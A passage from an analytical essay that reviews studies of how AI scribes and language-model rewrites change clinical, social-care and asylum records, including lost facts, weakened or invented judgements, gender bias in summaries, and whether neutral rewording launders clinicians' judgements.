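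The word count can improve even when a note loses information. "Believes" is on the list, and clinicians removed it 619 times. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, read 200 of the Irvine notes closely and found that clinicians deleted or rewrote clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Sometimes they replaced the clause with a verifiable fact, such as the patient's current dose of thyroid medication. Such an edit makes the note less stigmatizing by the word count, but it may also remove the patient's own explanation of her symptoms, a judgement the AI draft had kept.

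### Hedges in the same notes

The Irvine team also studied hedges, using largely the same material. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 62,811 pairs of sections, focusing on sentences that clinicians had reworded rather than deleted or written from scratch. The reworded text contained a hedge only after the edit in 4,803 sections, and only before it in 3,135. Clinicians added 10,381 hedges in these passages and removed 6,990.

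The number of hedges rose by 49%, partly because clinicians wrote more. The reworded text grew by 43% on average, from 3.8 to 5.45 words per section. The rate of hedging barely changed, from 2.9 hedges per hundred words before editing to 3.0 afterwards. The list of 536 hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often express no uncertainty.

Direct substitutions are better evidence because they don't depend on length. Clinicians replaced "likely" with "possibly" 71 times. The reverse isn't among the ten most common substitutions, so it happened at most 19 times. This suggests that clinicians found some drafts too confident, but 71 substitutions are not many in 62,811 sections. Overall, clinicians' changes in hedging made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

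The completely new sentences that clinicians wrote contained another 77,981 hedges. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare this with the number of hedges in the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted, so the net effect on the notes could be much smaller, or even negative.

### Two readings of the same edits

The Irvine studies could mean that the AI drafts were fairer than the clinicians, who then put doubt and blame back in. If so, a hospital might reasonably discourage some of this editing. The studies could also mean that the drafts lacked judgements that belonged in the record, and the clinicians supplied them. In that case, "apparently" would mark a fact that nobody had checked, and "possibly" a diagnosis that nobody had confirmed.

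Interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians partly support the second reading, at least for hedges. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), by Guo, Hu and colleagues, one clinician complained of saying "possibly" and getting a draft that made the diagnosis sound definite. Another said that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician says aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it. Only the first case involves the tool removing a hedge, because in the second the clinician hadn't voiced the uncertainty. A participant from psychiatry called the drafted assessments "severely lacking", because the work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

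Clinicians have other reasons to add hedges. One wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong. That hedge may reflect concern about lawsuits more than doubt about the diagnosis. Some edits also follow convention. Clinicians interviewed for *Listening to the note*, a study from Iowa, described extra work to fit AI drafts to local documentation styles, and many of the additions of "states" at Irvine could be edits of this kind.

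Neither Irvine count shows whether a doctor voiced a doubt that the tool then dropped or kept it private until editing the note, because the researchers had no recordings or transcripts of the consultations. The second seems more likely when the doubt is about the patient. Some of the clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues had learned to describe physical findings aloud, such as a rash on the right arm, so that the scribe would pick them up, but few clinicians would do the same with a doubt about the patient.

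The counts also can't show that using a scribe makes records less judgemental overall, since the researchers had no notes the same clinicians had written without one. A relatively small group of clinicians may have made many of the changes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), a companion study, classed 28 of 207 clinicians as high-intensity editors who probably restructured whole drafts.

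The two readings probably apply to different words. Adding "poor historian" is hard to defend, but changing "likely" to "possibly" before the test results are back is easy to defend. The 1,148 uses of "apparently" could fit either reading, and somebody would have to read them in context to find out which.

### More symptoms and fewer diagnoses

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. The notes came from four groups of visits, each about a quarter of the total: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and visits from the year before, also with no scribe. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, race and any earlier diagnosis of depression.

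GPT-4o rated the psychiatric symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas. The AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. For negative emotions such as fear and sadness, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.79 for human-scribed notes and 1.57 for unscribed notes from the same period. The patients seem to have been about equally well, since every group averaged 1.2 out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire.

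Yet 14% of the AI-scribed visits led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17% of the unscribed ones. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of any of these outcomes were 17% lower in the AI-scribed visits (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95).

Almost all of this difference was in diagnoses. Doctors recorded a depression diagnosis at 447 of the AI-scribed visits and 604 of the unscribed ones. Referrals were nearly equal, at 151 and 150, and the difference in antidepressant prescriptions, 275 against 317, was not statistically significant. So the study is fairly good evidence of fewer recorded diagnoses, but not of less treatment. Since a diagnosis is a professional judgement, the AI-scribed visits produced more observations but fewer recorded judgements.

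This doesn't show that the scribe removed anything, since the doctor normally enters the diagnosis and may never have made one. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make doctors less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills. On this explanation, doctors have to decide whether a patient is depressed when they write the assessment themselves, but can skim a finished draft without deciding. Visits with human scribes showed no similar drop, so the explanation would have to involve something more specific than having someone else write the note.

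The patients may also have differed. Despite the matching, 17% of the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the unscribed group, and an earlier diagnosis raised the odds of the outcome about 21-fold. The researchers adjusted for this, but with a predictor this strong, even small errors in the adjustment could matter. They had no information about the doctors, and those who took up AI scribes early may already have been less inclined to diagnose depression.

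Length may partly explain the higher symptom scores, since AI-scribed notes were 72% longer than unscribed ones and gave GPT-4o more to find. But it can't fully explain them, because human-scribed notes were even longer and scored lower. Perhaps the AI scribes also recorded passing remarks about tiredness or bad sleep that a person would have left out as unimportant. Leaving something out is a judgement too, and a record that includes every complaint no longer shows which ones the doctor took seriously.

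It is also unclear whether the missing diagnoses harmed patients. Some may have been old labels that no longer applied, and the study didn't follow patients to see whether anyone went without care they needed.

### Detail lost in rewording

The Irvine and Massachusetts studies concern scribes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) examines something closer to pasting a finished note into a model. The researchers had three small open models paraphrase 4.6 million hospital notes, asking for the "high-quality English" of medical professionals. They had every original, so they could check directly what the paraphrases left out.

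The researchers broke a sample of notes into single facts and calculated recall, the share of the original's facts that the new version still supported. A version of Llama 3.1 kept 59% of the facts and a Mistral model kept 81%. On notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama kept 31% and Mistral 72%. Most of what the models wrote was correct (90% for Llama and 97% for Mistral), so a check that looked only for false statements would have missed most of the lost facts. Although the models paraphrased a very large number of notes, this part of the study covered just 25 of them, and only five were long.

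Splitting the long notes into pieces of about 150 words raised Llama's recall to 79%. The share of its statements that were correct fell slightly, to 87%, because the model sometimes wrongly inferred context that was in another piece.

The paraphrases preserved the general picture better than the details. Programs trained on them predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as programs trained on the originals, but were clearly worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes. When the models paraphrased their own output five times, diagnosis coding kept getting worse, while readmission predictions stayed stable. A detail like "Not safe to go home alone" could disappear from a long note without much effect on a prediction of whether the patient will die.

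Limited evidence suggests that models may be especially likely to leave out judgements. "Mental process", which covers thoughts and emotions, was the second most common type of medical concept that the models omitted. But the count relied on matching vocabulary, so a synonym could look like an omission, and it didn't separate a patient's state of mind from a doctor's opinion.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen list an error in the paraphrase of a note about a man with low blood sugar. The note read "He states that he is asymptomatic", although the rest of it showed that he had symptoms. The paraphrase described him as asymptomatic. The word "states" had kept the man's account separate from the doctor's findings. It is also the word that the Irvine clinicians added most often, and the Irvine list counts it as stigmatizing.

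These models are small and now old, though a hospital might still choose to run one on its own computers. The leading models of late 2026 probably lose much less, but the study didn't test any frontier models. The instruction was also for a "diverse paraphrase", which encourages more change than a request to tidy up a note.

### Clinicians who soften their own notes

Professionals also leave judgements out without a model's help, especially when they know patients will read the record. In *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, DesRoches and colleagues surveyed clinicians at three US health systems whose patients could read their notes. Among the physicians, 58% said they had changed how they used language that might seem critical of the patient, and 41% said the same of terms such as "noncompliant" and "patient denies".

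Those changes are much like those a neutral rewriting tool is supposed to make, but others went further. *Generative Language Models and Open Notes* reports from the same survey that 23% of physicians had changed how they wrote differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, and that 22% thought their notes had become less valuable to colleagues. Only 27% of invited clinicians responded, and people with strong feelings about the policy may have been more likely to answer.

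Later accounts can make the survey's findings sound more definite than they are. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* says around half of primary care physicians omit terms like "noncompliant" or modify how they document sensitive information. The survey's published figures are for physicians who changed how they used such terms, which could mean dropping them, explaining them or using them less often.

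Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, reviewed 42 studies and found that between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. Some left out tentative diagnoses, particularly of serious illnesses, and "gut feelings" that might have helped the next clinician. Some kept their judgements in private notes, known as shadow records, which colleagues couldn't see.

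Only eight of the 42 studies examined actual notes, and their results were mixed. Clinicians may also overestimate the problem in advance, since in two studies more of them expected to be less candid than later said they were. *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* found that 52.8% of clinicians at the University of Kansas hospital had changed how they wrote, but more than 80% thought their notes were as useful to other clinicians as before. So clinicians seem able to drop a good deal of critical language without losing what colleagues need.

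A German study shows both the benefit and the risk of letting patients read their psychiatric notes. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared 876 notes from before and after patients had access. On a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (present), demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21 and stigmatizing language from 1.32 to 1.10. But three of the ten clinicians interviewed said they deliberately left some things out, such as worries about a coming crisis or suicidality. The study excluded patients who were suicidal at the start, so the omissions might matter more in ordinary practice.

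The German clinicians had a safeguard that most professionals don't. They wrote their usual notes in the clinic's internal system, then copied or adapted them for a separate patient portal. A psychologist who left a risk out of the patient's version could still record it in the internal notes, and one psychologist said they would emphasise risks more when writing for colleagues. In the United States, patients and colleagues generally read the same note.

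Clinicians face a stricter form of the same pressure with an ambient scribe, because the patient hears everything it picks up. Yet the Irvine clinicians later added "apparently" and "refused" to notes that patients could generally read online, so at least some of them either didn't find the words offensive or thought their colleagues needed to see them.

Clinicians who soften their own notes know what they are leaving out, so they can drop the insult and keep the warning, replace a label with a fact, or phone the next doctor. But a judgement that a clinician never writes down leaves no trace, whereas a hospital could keep the original of a note that a model rewrites.

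## When the judgement changes in strength, meaning or source

A distorted judgement can be harder for a careful reader to notice than a missing one. Someone planning the discharge of the 74-year-old woman in the constructed note would probably ring the ward if the note gave no opinion on whether she could go home, but would have less reason to ring if it gave the wrong opinion.

If a patient's record says "Not safe to go home alone", a model can change the strength, meaning or source of that judgement. "May benefit from some support at home" is weaker, and the team could discharge her tonight and arrange a visit for next week. "Should not travel home alone" is as firm as the original but applies only to the journey, so a lift from her daughter would be enough. "Does not feel safe going home alone" makes the judgement the patient's own. A nurse might then try to reassure her, which wouldn't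 make her less likely to fall.

A judgement can also become stronger, as when AI drafts turned a clinician's "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Models have shifted the stance of essays and social media posts too, but readers of a medical note may have to act on it within the hour.

### Psychiatric notes rewritten for patients

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), a study from a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany, compares 63 real notes with a model's rewrites of them. Nineteen psychiatrists had written the notes for colleagues about outpatients with severe mental illness. The researchers translated the notes into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, rewrite them in empathetic language that patients could easily understand. The model was instructed to include only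 judgements that the note stated explicitly and to keep the original wording of assessments where possible. Three psychiatrists shared the work of comparing the rewrites with the originals.

One note contained the assessment "No suicidality." In the rewrite, the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". The researchers object that suicidality also includes intentions and behaviour, so the new wording covers only part of what the psychiatrist had ruled out.

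The source of the judgement arguably changed as well. "No suicidality" is a psychiatrist's conclusion, which may rest on the patient's manner, history and plans for the following week. "Does not express" only describes what the patient didn't say. It would also be true of a patient who was hiding a plan, or one nobody had asked. An emergency doctor reading the rewrite couldn't tell whether anyone had assessed the risk.

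If the psychiatrist just asked the patient and wrote down the answer in professional shorthand, the rewrite describes the evidence more accurately than the original does. But the model couldn't have known this from two words. "The psychiatrist found no suicidal thoughts, plans or behaviour" would have been just as easy for a patient to read, and would have kept the full meaning and shown who made the judgement.

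Another note recorded that a patient's aggression and urge to punish "have disappeared - no more taking Paracetamol". The patient had been taking paracetamol, which can damage the liver, as a form of self-harm, so stopping was a sign of recovery. The model's version still recorded that the patient had stopped, but in a separate sentence, so the paracetamol seemed to be a prescribed medicine and stopping it a possible problem with treatment. The model also weakened "disappeared" to "subsided" and added "The patient reports", although the original didn't say whose observation this was.

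Some errors moved a difficulty from one person to another. In one note, a patient found it hard to set boundaries with a mother who visited every day, but in the rewrite the patient's father found it hard. A therapist who relied on the rewrite might spend a session on the wrong relationship.

The model also added judgements that nobody had made. A brief record of a phone call mentioned that the patient's family doctor was going on vacation, and the model added that this "may impact their ongoing care". A colleague would take this for the psychiatrist's own concern, and might arrange cover that the psychiatrist had thought unnecessary.

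All three psychiatrists checked 20 of the rewritten notes and found 134 errors, or 6.7 per note. Speculation accounted for 41% of the errors and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. Twelve notes contained misinterpreted psychiatric terms, as in the suicidality example, and eight contained errors about who did or said something.

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found no omissions, which they think is partly because their instructions emphasised keeping all the content. However, the published instructions restrict additions much more clearly than omissions, and the model still added a great deal. A simpler explanation is that the original notes averaged only 88 words (the rewrites averaged 122), so there was little reason to cut anything. The result also depends on what counts as an omission, because reducing "suicidality" to suicidal thoughts leaves out intentions and behaviour.

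These counts are rough. Agreement between the three psychiatrists was 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. Translation may also have slightly changed some meanings before the model saw the notes, although two of the researchers checked every translation against the German.

The researchers expect newer models to make fewer attribution and content errors. This seems likely, particularly for mistakes like reading "n3", a German package size, as "three times a day" in an antidepressant prescription. But a newer model might still change "No suicidality" to "Does not express any suicidal thoughts", because that is a fluent translation of a technical term into everyday language, which is much of what the researchers had asked for.

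### The same needs, described more and less strongly

A slight change in the strength of a judgement can look like an ordinary choice of words in a single summary. Researchers can detect it more easily by changing one fact about the people described and comparing many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London.

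The method is called a counterfactual comparison, because it asks what a model would have written if the same person had been of the other gender. Rickman uses a standard definition of fairness:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Ŷ is the model's output, A is the person's gender and X is everything else about them. The arrow means the researcher sets the gender to a particular value. The equation requires any output y to be equally likely whether the researcher leaves the gender as it was (a) or changes it (a′).

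Rickman had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, produce a version of each description with the gender swapped, then discarded any pair that differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence. Descriptions that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts were also excluded, since changing the pronouns would have changed the situation. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's announcement of the study mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

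The largest differences came from a 2024 version of Google's Gemma. These are some of the words it used at different rates, in 3,702 summaries for each gender:

| Word | Uses in summaries about women | Uses in summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma described one man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Given the same notes about a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, it wrote that the man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had experienced "health complications".

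The source of a judgement could change too. A man was described as "unable to receive chemotherapy", but for the woman, chemotherapy "is not recommended". The first phrase describes a limit on what the patient can have, while the second suggests that a doctor considered the treatment and advised against it. Someone reviewing the case might ask why the man can't have chemotherapy, but assume that a specialist has already decided against it for the woman.

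To test the differences in individual words, Rickman used a regression that compares versions of the same description:

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁ × male + length limit + description

The variable "male" is 1 for summaries about men and 0 for summaries about women. For "complex", β₁ was 0.46, and e^0.46 is about 1.58, so Gemma used the word about 58% more often for men. Because some of the thousands of words would differ by chance, Rickman also required each word to pass a second test, with a correction that limits the expected proportion of false discoveries.

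The tests may still make the results for individual words look more certain than they are. The six summaries of one description are likely to resemble each other, so a single unusual case can contribute several uses of a word. The overall pattern is more convincing because it also appeared in about 400 artificial case notes.

The pattern is modest, however. "Complex" appeared about 4.5 times per hundred summaries of men and 2.8 times per hundred summaries of women, so most pairs didn't differ in their use of the word. Words about physical health were 5% more common for men, and words about mental health 8% more common. A social worker comparing two summaries might never notice the difference, but a council with thousands of clients could end up giving women somewhat less care. Rickman told LSE that access to social care depends on perceived need. The study didn't test whether social workers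 who read the summaries made different decisions.

Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had mentioned a condition that wasn't in the original, so invented diagnoses don't explain the differences. When a diagnosis appeared only in the man's summary, Gemma had nearly always left it out of the woman's.

The format of the summaries may partly explain the effect. Gemma often began a woman's summary with "The text describes" and a list of topics, but began a man's with the man himself. Listing topics leaves less room to say what is wrong with the person, especially in the shortest summaries. The effect would be just as unfair, but it might be easier to fix than if Gemma tended to take women's illnesses less seriously.

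The study's two older models, both from 2019, showed less consistent differences between women's and men's summaries. One of them, Meta's BART, ended a woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The man's summary omitted this, though it was in his notes too. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence how a professional treats someone.

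Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, which is good evidence that a model can summarise these records without this particular bias. However, Llama 3 may have had an advantage because it had also cleaned up and gender-swapped the descriptions.

The result doesn't show that Llama 3's summaries were accurate, because a counterfactual comparison detects only unequal treatment. A model that played down everyone's needs by the same amount would pass. The German researchers could see how much a rewrite had changed the original, but not whether the change would have been smaller for another patient.

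Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year and gave opposite results, so neither result reliably predicts how a later model will behave. According to LSE, it is unclear which models English councils use. Rickman published the code, so a council could run the comparison on its own records and model, and repeat it after each update.

### Longer notes in a more uniform style

A judgement's strength also depends on how much text surrounds it. A reader is much more likely to miss "mild suicidal ideation" on a full page than in a four-line note.

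In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) asked 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists (specialists in general adult medicine) to write notes on two invented patients, one with depression and the other with schizophrenia. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote notes on the same patients, once as a psychiatrist and once as an internist. The physicians wrote 118 notes and the models apparently wrote 16, although the paper also gives the models' total as eight.

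The models' notes were consistently longer and more repetitive. In the depression case, "suicidal ideation" was among the ten most characteristic terms in both groups of physicians' notes. It wasn't in the top ten for the models in either role, where "family" ranked first. This suggests that suicidal thoughts took up a smaller share of the models' notes. It doesn't show that the models left them out, since a longer note contains more terms that could rank in the top ten.

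The researchers also compared structure by counting the edits needed to turn one note into another, relative to its length. Psychiatrists' notes formed one group and internists' notes another, and the models' notes differed from both. Telling a model which specialist to imitate made little difference. But much of the distance between the models' notes and the physicians' came from their length. Turning one psychiatrist's note into another's took 2.4 added words for each word of the original, while turning it into a model's psychiatric note took about 21.

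A further measure, entropy, captures how varied a group's vocabulary is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of each term among all the terms a group used for a depressed state. Psychiatrists scored 3.2, equivalent to using about nine terms equally often, and models writing as psychiatrists scored 2.7, equivalent to about six. Internists had the least variety, at 2.0, or four terms. The researchers' check suggests that the small number of model notes could explain the models' lower score, so this is weak evidence that models use less varied terms than psychiatrists.

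The choice between "low mood", "depressive state" and "major depressive disorder" is partly a choice of strength. Colleagues can also learn how a particular psychiatrist uses words. If a psychiatrist rarely writes "worried", the word is a stronger warning than it would be from someone who writes it every day. A model that reworded every psychiatrist's notes into the same vocabulary would make such differences harder to see. Arihisa and colleagues had models write notes from scratch, so their study can't show whether this happens when a model rewords existing notes. They also present their results as descriptions of style, not as measures of quality or safety.

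### Social work, courts and asylum interviews

The evidence from social work comes mainly from interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute consulted 39 social workers at 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription tools, which usually also write summaries. According to Professional Social Work Magazine, one of them said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. The social worker caught the mistake before it reached the case notes. In the German example, a psychiatrist's assessment of suicide risk became narrower, whereas this mistake would have added a risk to the record that nobody had raised and attributed it to the client.

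Several participants found the AI documents "very academic and very formal" and less centred on the person. Others worried that the tools removed their professional judgement and voice. The study can't show how often this happened. Most of the comments are about notes drafted from conversations, not finished notes that a model had reworded.

Participants also described large benefits. Some thought the tools recorded information they would otherwise have forgotten, and one had often worked into the early hours to keep up with paperwork. A social worker who writes up the day's visits after midnight may also make a worry sound firmer than it was, or forget whether the mother or the grandmother voiced it. An AI draft could therefore distort judgements and still be more accurate than the note it replaced.

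The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports "many resonances" between the study and probation work, where official records also follow people for years. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) argues on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute that the tools need robust regulation, testing and guidance. Britain's Department for Education has since published non-statutory guidance for social care in England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026).

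A change of source can have serious consequences in court. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE about court decisions on whether to take a child into care. If a social worker's record attributes suicidal thoughts to a parent and the parent replies "I didn't say that", the court would want the recording, but some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Lefley adds that parents could also exploit the missing recording to deny things they did say.

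Police and prosecutors in England have been more cautious. Their joint procedure for AI transcription in criminal cases stresses keeping the original audio, according to Hilborne. This shows that they take seriously the risk of a transcript changing what a witness said, but not how often that happens.

Even with the audio, a court might find it hard to tell whose judgement it was reading. Three scholars quoted in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* argue that a scribe is less like a stenographer than like another clinician in the room, "making selections, and importing assumptions". That comparison fairly describes what the software does to a conversation, but a lawyer could ask a second clinician what they heard and why they chose a particular word, and can't question a scribe in this way.

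The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI summaries in asylum cases, where decisions often depend on whether officials believe the applicant. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked (22%) failed. Applicants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, which is what the decision maker reads. The ministry hasn't published its marking form, so a failure could mean anything from a wrong date to a changed account of torture. If a summary made an applicant sound less certain than they had been, an official might count the uncertainty against them.

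### When the kinder version is less accurate

A distortion that makes someone look better is harder to judge than one that makes them look worse. In the German study, the note "forgot appointment, apologizes" was rewritten to say that the patient "expressed regret" and apologised "for the oversight". The emotion is made up, but it flatters the patient and probably harms nobody.

Gemma's summaries of women are more troubling because they could easily pass as respectful. A council allocates home care according to need, so "Despite her limitations, she is independent" could lead to a woman getting fewer hours of help. But the sentence also credits her with coping, and many people would rather read it about themselves than "disabled individual", which Gemma called several of the men.

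Some kinder rewrites can still be justified, because the original judgement may be wrong. Suppose an exhausted doctor writes that a depressed woman "makes no effort", and a model changes this to "finds daily tasks difficult". The rewrite doesn't accurately report the doctor's judgement, but it may well describe the patient more accurately.

The model's charitable interpretation is a guess, made without observing the woman. The model might make the same guess about a man who really had stopped trying, and a reader couldn't tell which guess was right. The doctor, who watched the woman struggle to get dressed, could make the same edit for better reasons.

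A model that always guessed charitably might still be right more often than a doctor who was always harsh. That could be good enough for remarks about character, since calling a rude patient pleasant does little damage. But a patient wrongly described as safe or independent can fall and lie on the floor overnight. So it makes sense to tolerate some charitable guesses about a patient's character, but far fewer about what she needs or what might happen to her.

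Hospitals could also keep the professional note unchanged and give the patient a gentler version. This would do less harm, because colleagues would still see "No suicidality". But patients also act on what they read. A woman who reads that she "may benefit from some support at home" has less reason to accept a carer than one who reads that her doctor thinks she isn't safe alone.

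## When the judgement survives in neutral wording

Rewording can also hide the fact that a statement is a judgement, and whose judgement it is, while the judgement still influences readers. Suppose a model changes "Claims she did not hit her head" in the constructed note about the 74-year-old woman to "History regarding head injury unreliable", where "history" means the patient's own account. The next doctor will still doubt her, but nothing in the new wording suggests that a particular doctor listened to her and didn't believe her.

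"Reports that she did not hit her head" would remove the doubt altogether. "The admitting doctor suspects that she did hit her head" would be an accurate paraphrase. It is as polite as the softened version, and a colleague who reads it can ring the admitting doctor and ask why.

Euphemism is harder to tell apart from laundering, because the same word can be either, depending on who reads it. A nurse who has worked on the ward for a year knows that "challenging" means somebody became frustrated with the patient, so for that nurse the word is a euphemism. A judge reading the same file may take it for a clinical description, in which case the judgement has been laundered.

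Euphemisms can also influence people who don't feel misled. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) found that people judged actions more favourably when a milder term replaced a harsh one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture", but considered both kinds of description largely truthful. In eight experiments with 4,828 participants, reported in Walker's *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), knowing more about an action weakened the effect of the wording but didn't eliminate it. By the same logic, the phrase "challenging interactions" should influence readers less in a note that also describes what the patient did.

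### The argument in three premises

The argument that neutral rewording launders judgements has three premises:

1. A writer's judgement affects which facts go into a record.
2. Neutral rewording changes the words but keeps the same selection of facts.
3. Readers trust neutral prose more than openly judgemental prose.

If all three are true, a reworded judgement can keep influencing decisions while readers examine it less. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the model reproduced every fact correctly.

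### Facts that carry a judgement

A news report can be slanted by its choice of facts even when its wording is neutral. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) compared reports of 100 events by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators marked 1,727 passages that tended to sway readers for or against someone. In 72.3% of these, the slant came from the information the outlet had included, and in the rest from its wording. For example, a Fox article on Democratic candidates demanding the release of an official report mentioned that they were also collecting supporters' email addresses, which makes them look opportunistic without any loaded words.

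The proportion may differ in medical notes. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid biased language, and a doctor finishing notes late at night may take less care. The annotators also often disagreed at first about which passages to mark.

*Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* quotes a note about a patient with a violent injury who "states he cannot lift his right arm". The note also records that he had raised his arms above his head several times earlier that day to pull himself up in bed. If a model changed "states" to "reports" and deleted the "although" that joins the two facts, many readers would still conclude that he was exaggerating.

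But the same facts could mean that he has developed a new weakness since the morning, which might need urgent attention. The writer's disbelief shows mainly in the decision to put the facts side by side. A neutral rewrite would keep them together but remove "although", which shows that the writer thought they conflicted.

Many facts are in a record for other reasons. Nurses measure everyone's blood pressure, and record software requires many other details. The first premise is therefore most convincing for the parts of a note where the writer chooses what to mention.

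### Whether rewording keeps the same facts

A model that faithfully rewords a single note keeps its facts, even if the writer selected them unfairly. Less careful models drop some facts, as the small models that paraphrased hospital notes did, but there is no particular reason to expect them to drop the ones that were unfair to include.

Models can correct a slanted selection of information when they have something to compare it with. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), models wrote neutral articles from the reports of politically opposed sources. Most of the bias they removed was in the choice of information, and the share of biased wording barely changed. The paper suggests that information reported by only one side is often there to sway readers, which makes it a useful clue to bias.

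A single medical note has no opposing report. A summarising tool might have several notes about the same patient, but leaving out everything recorded by only one person would be dangerous, because sometimes only one nurse notices a bruise.

A hospital could also let a rewriting tool delete medically irrelevant details, such as the bus token in the harsh note about Mr. R, the man with sickle cell disease. The second premise would then be only partly true. However, the model would have to decide what was relevant, and a social worker might infer from the bus token that Mr. R's girlfriend can't afford to visit.

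### Whether readers trust neutral prose more

No published experiment seems to have tested the third premise with clinical or other professional records. The closest evidence is about health forums, scientific debates and politics, and it is mixed.

Some research suggests that readers trust neutral wording more. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) showed 270 German students a forum post about brain scanning, either with or without added remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" Readers of the neutral version found the information more credible and its author more knowledgeable and less manipulative, although the researchers had expected enthusiasm to help. *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), by the same researchers, found that aggressive language made scientists in a debate seem less trustworthy and their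 information less credible.

Readers can trust a writer more without being more willing to accept what they write. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues gave 222 prospective teachers a newspaper article about two experts who disagreed. Those who read a neutral version rated the experts' expertise and integrity higher than those who read an uncivil version did, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how useful the findings would be in a classroom.

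Openly stating a judgement doesn't always reduce readers' trust in the writer. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2023), Agley, Xiao and colleagues showed 1,526 US adults a social media post about a face mask study, with or without the study's recommendations about what people should do. Adding the recommendations had no overall effect on trust. Readers of a medical note might similarly accept "Not safe to go home alone" but be put off by "Difficult and demanding".

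Readers who already share a judgement may even prefer loaded language. Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, studied 1,121 Democrats and Republicans and found that they trusted speakers who used their own side's terms, such as "expand voting rights", more than speakers who used neutral ones, such as "expand mail-in voting". They had far less trust in speakers who used the other side's terms. A doctor who already thinks that patients asking for opioids are manipulative might find a harsh note more convincing than a neutral one.

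*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) is the closest test of rewording by a language model. In one experiment, 179 US Republicans read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. Each headline was either the original or a version in which a model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The rewording had no effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on readers' willingness to consider the viewpoint. In a second experiment, a model also changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives then trusted them more.

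This result suggests that a slant can survive a change of words, as the laundering argument claims, since the readers responded only when the framing changed too. But the milder words didn't make them more trusting, which counts against another part of the argument. Republicans reading MSNBC, though, are probably on their guard in a way that a doctor reading a colleague's note is not.

Feroz and Kunst also had six language models simulate the participants. The simulated participants responded to the milder headlines, although the real ones hadn't. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model to predict how staff will read a reworded note.

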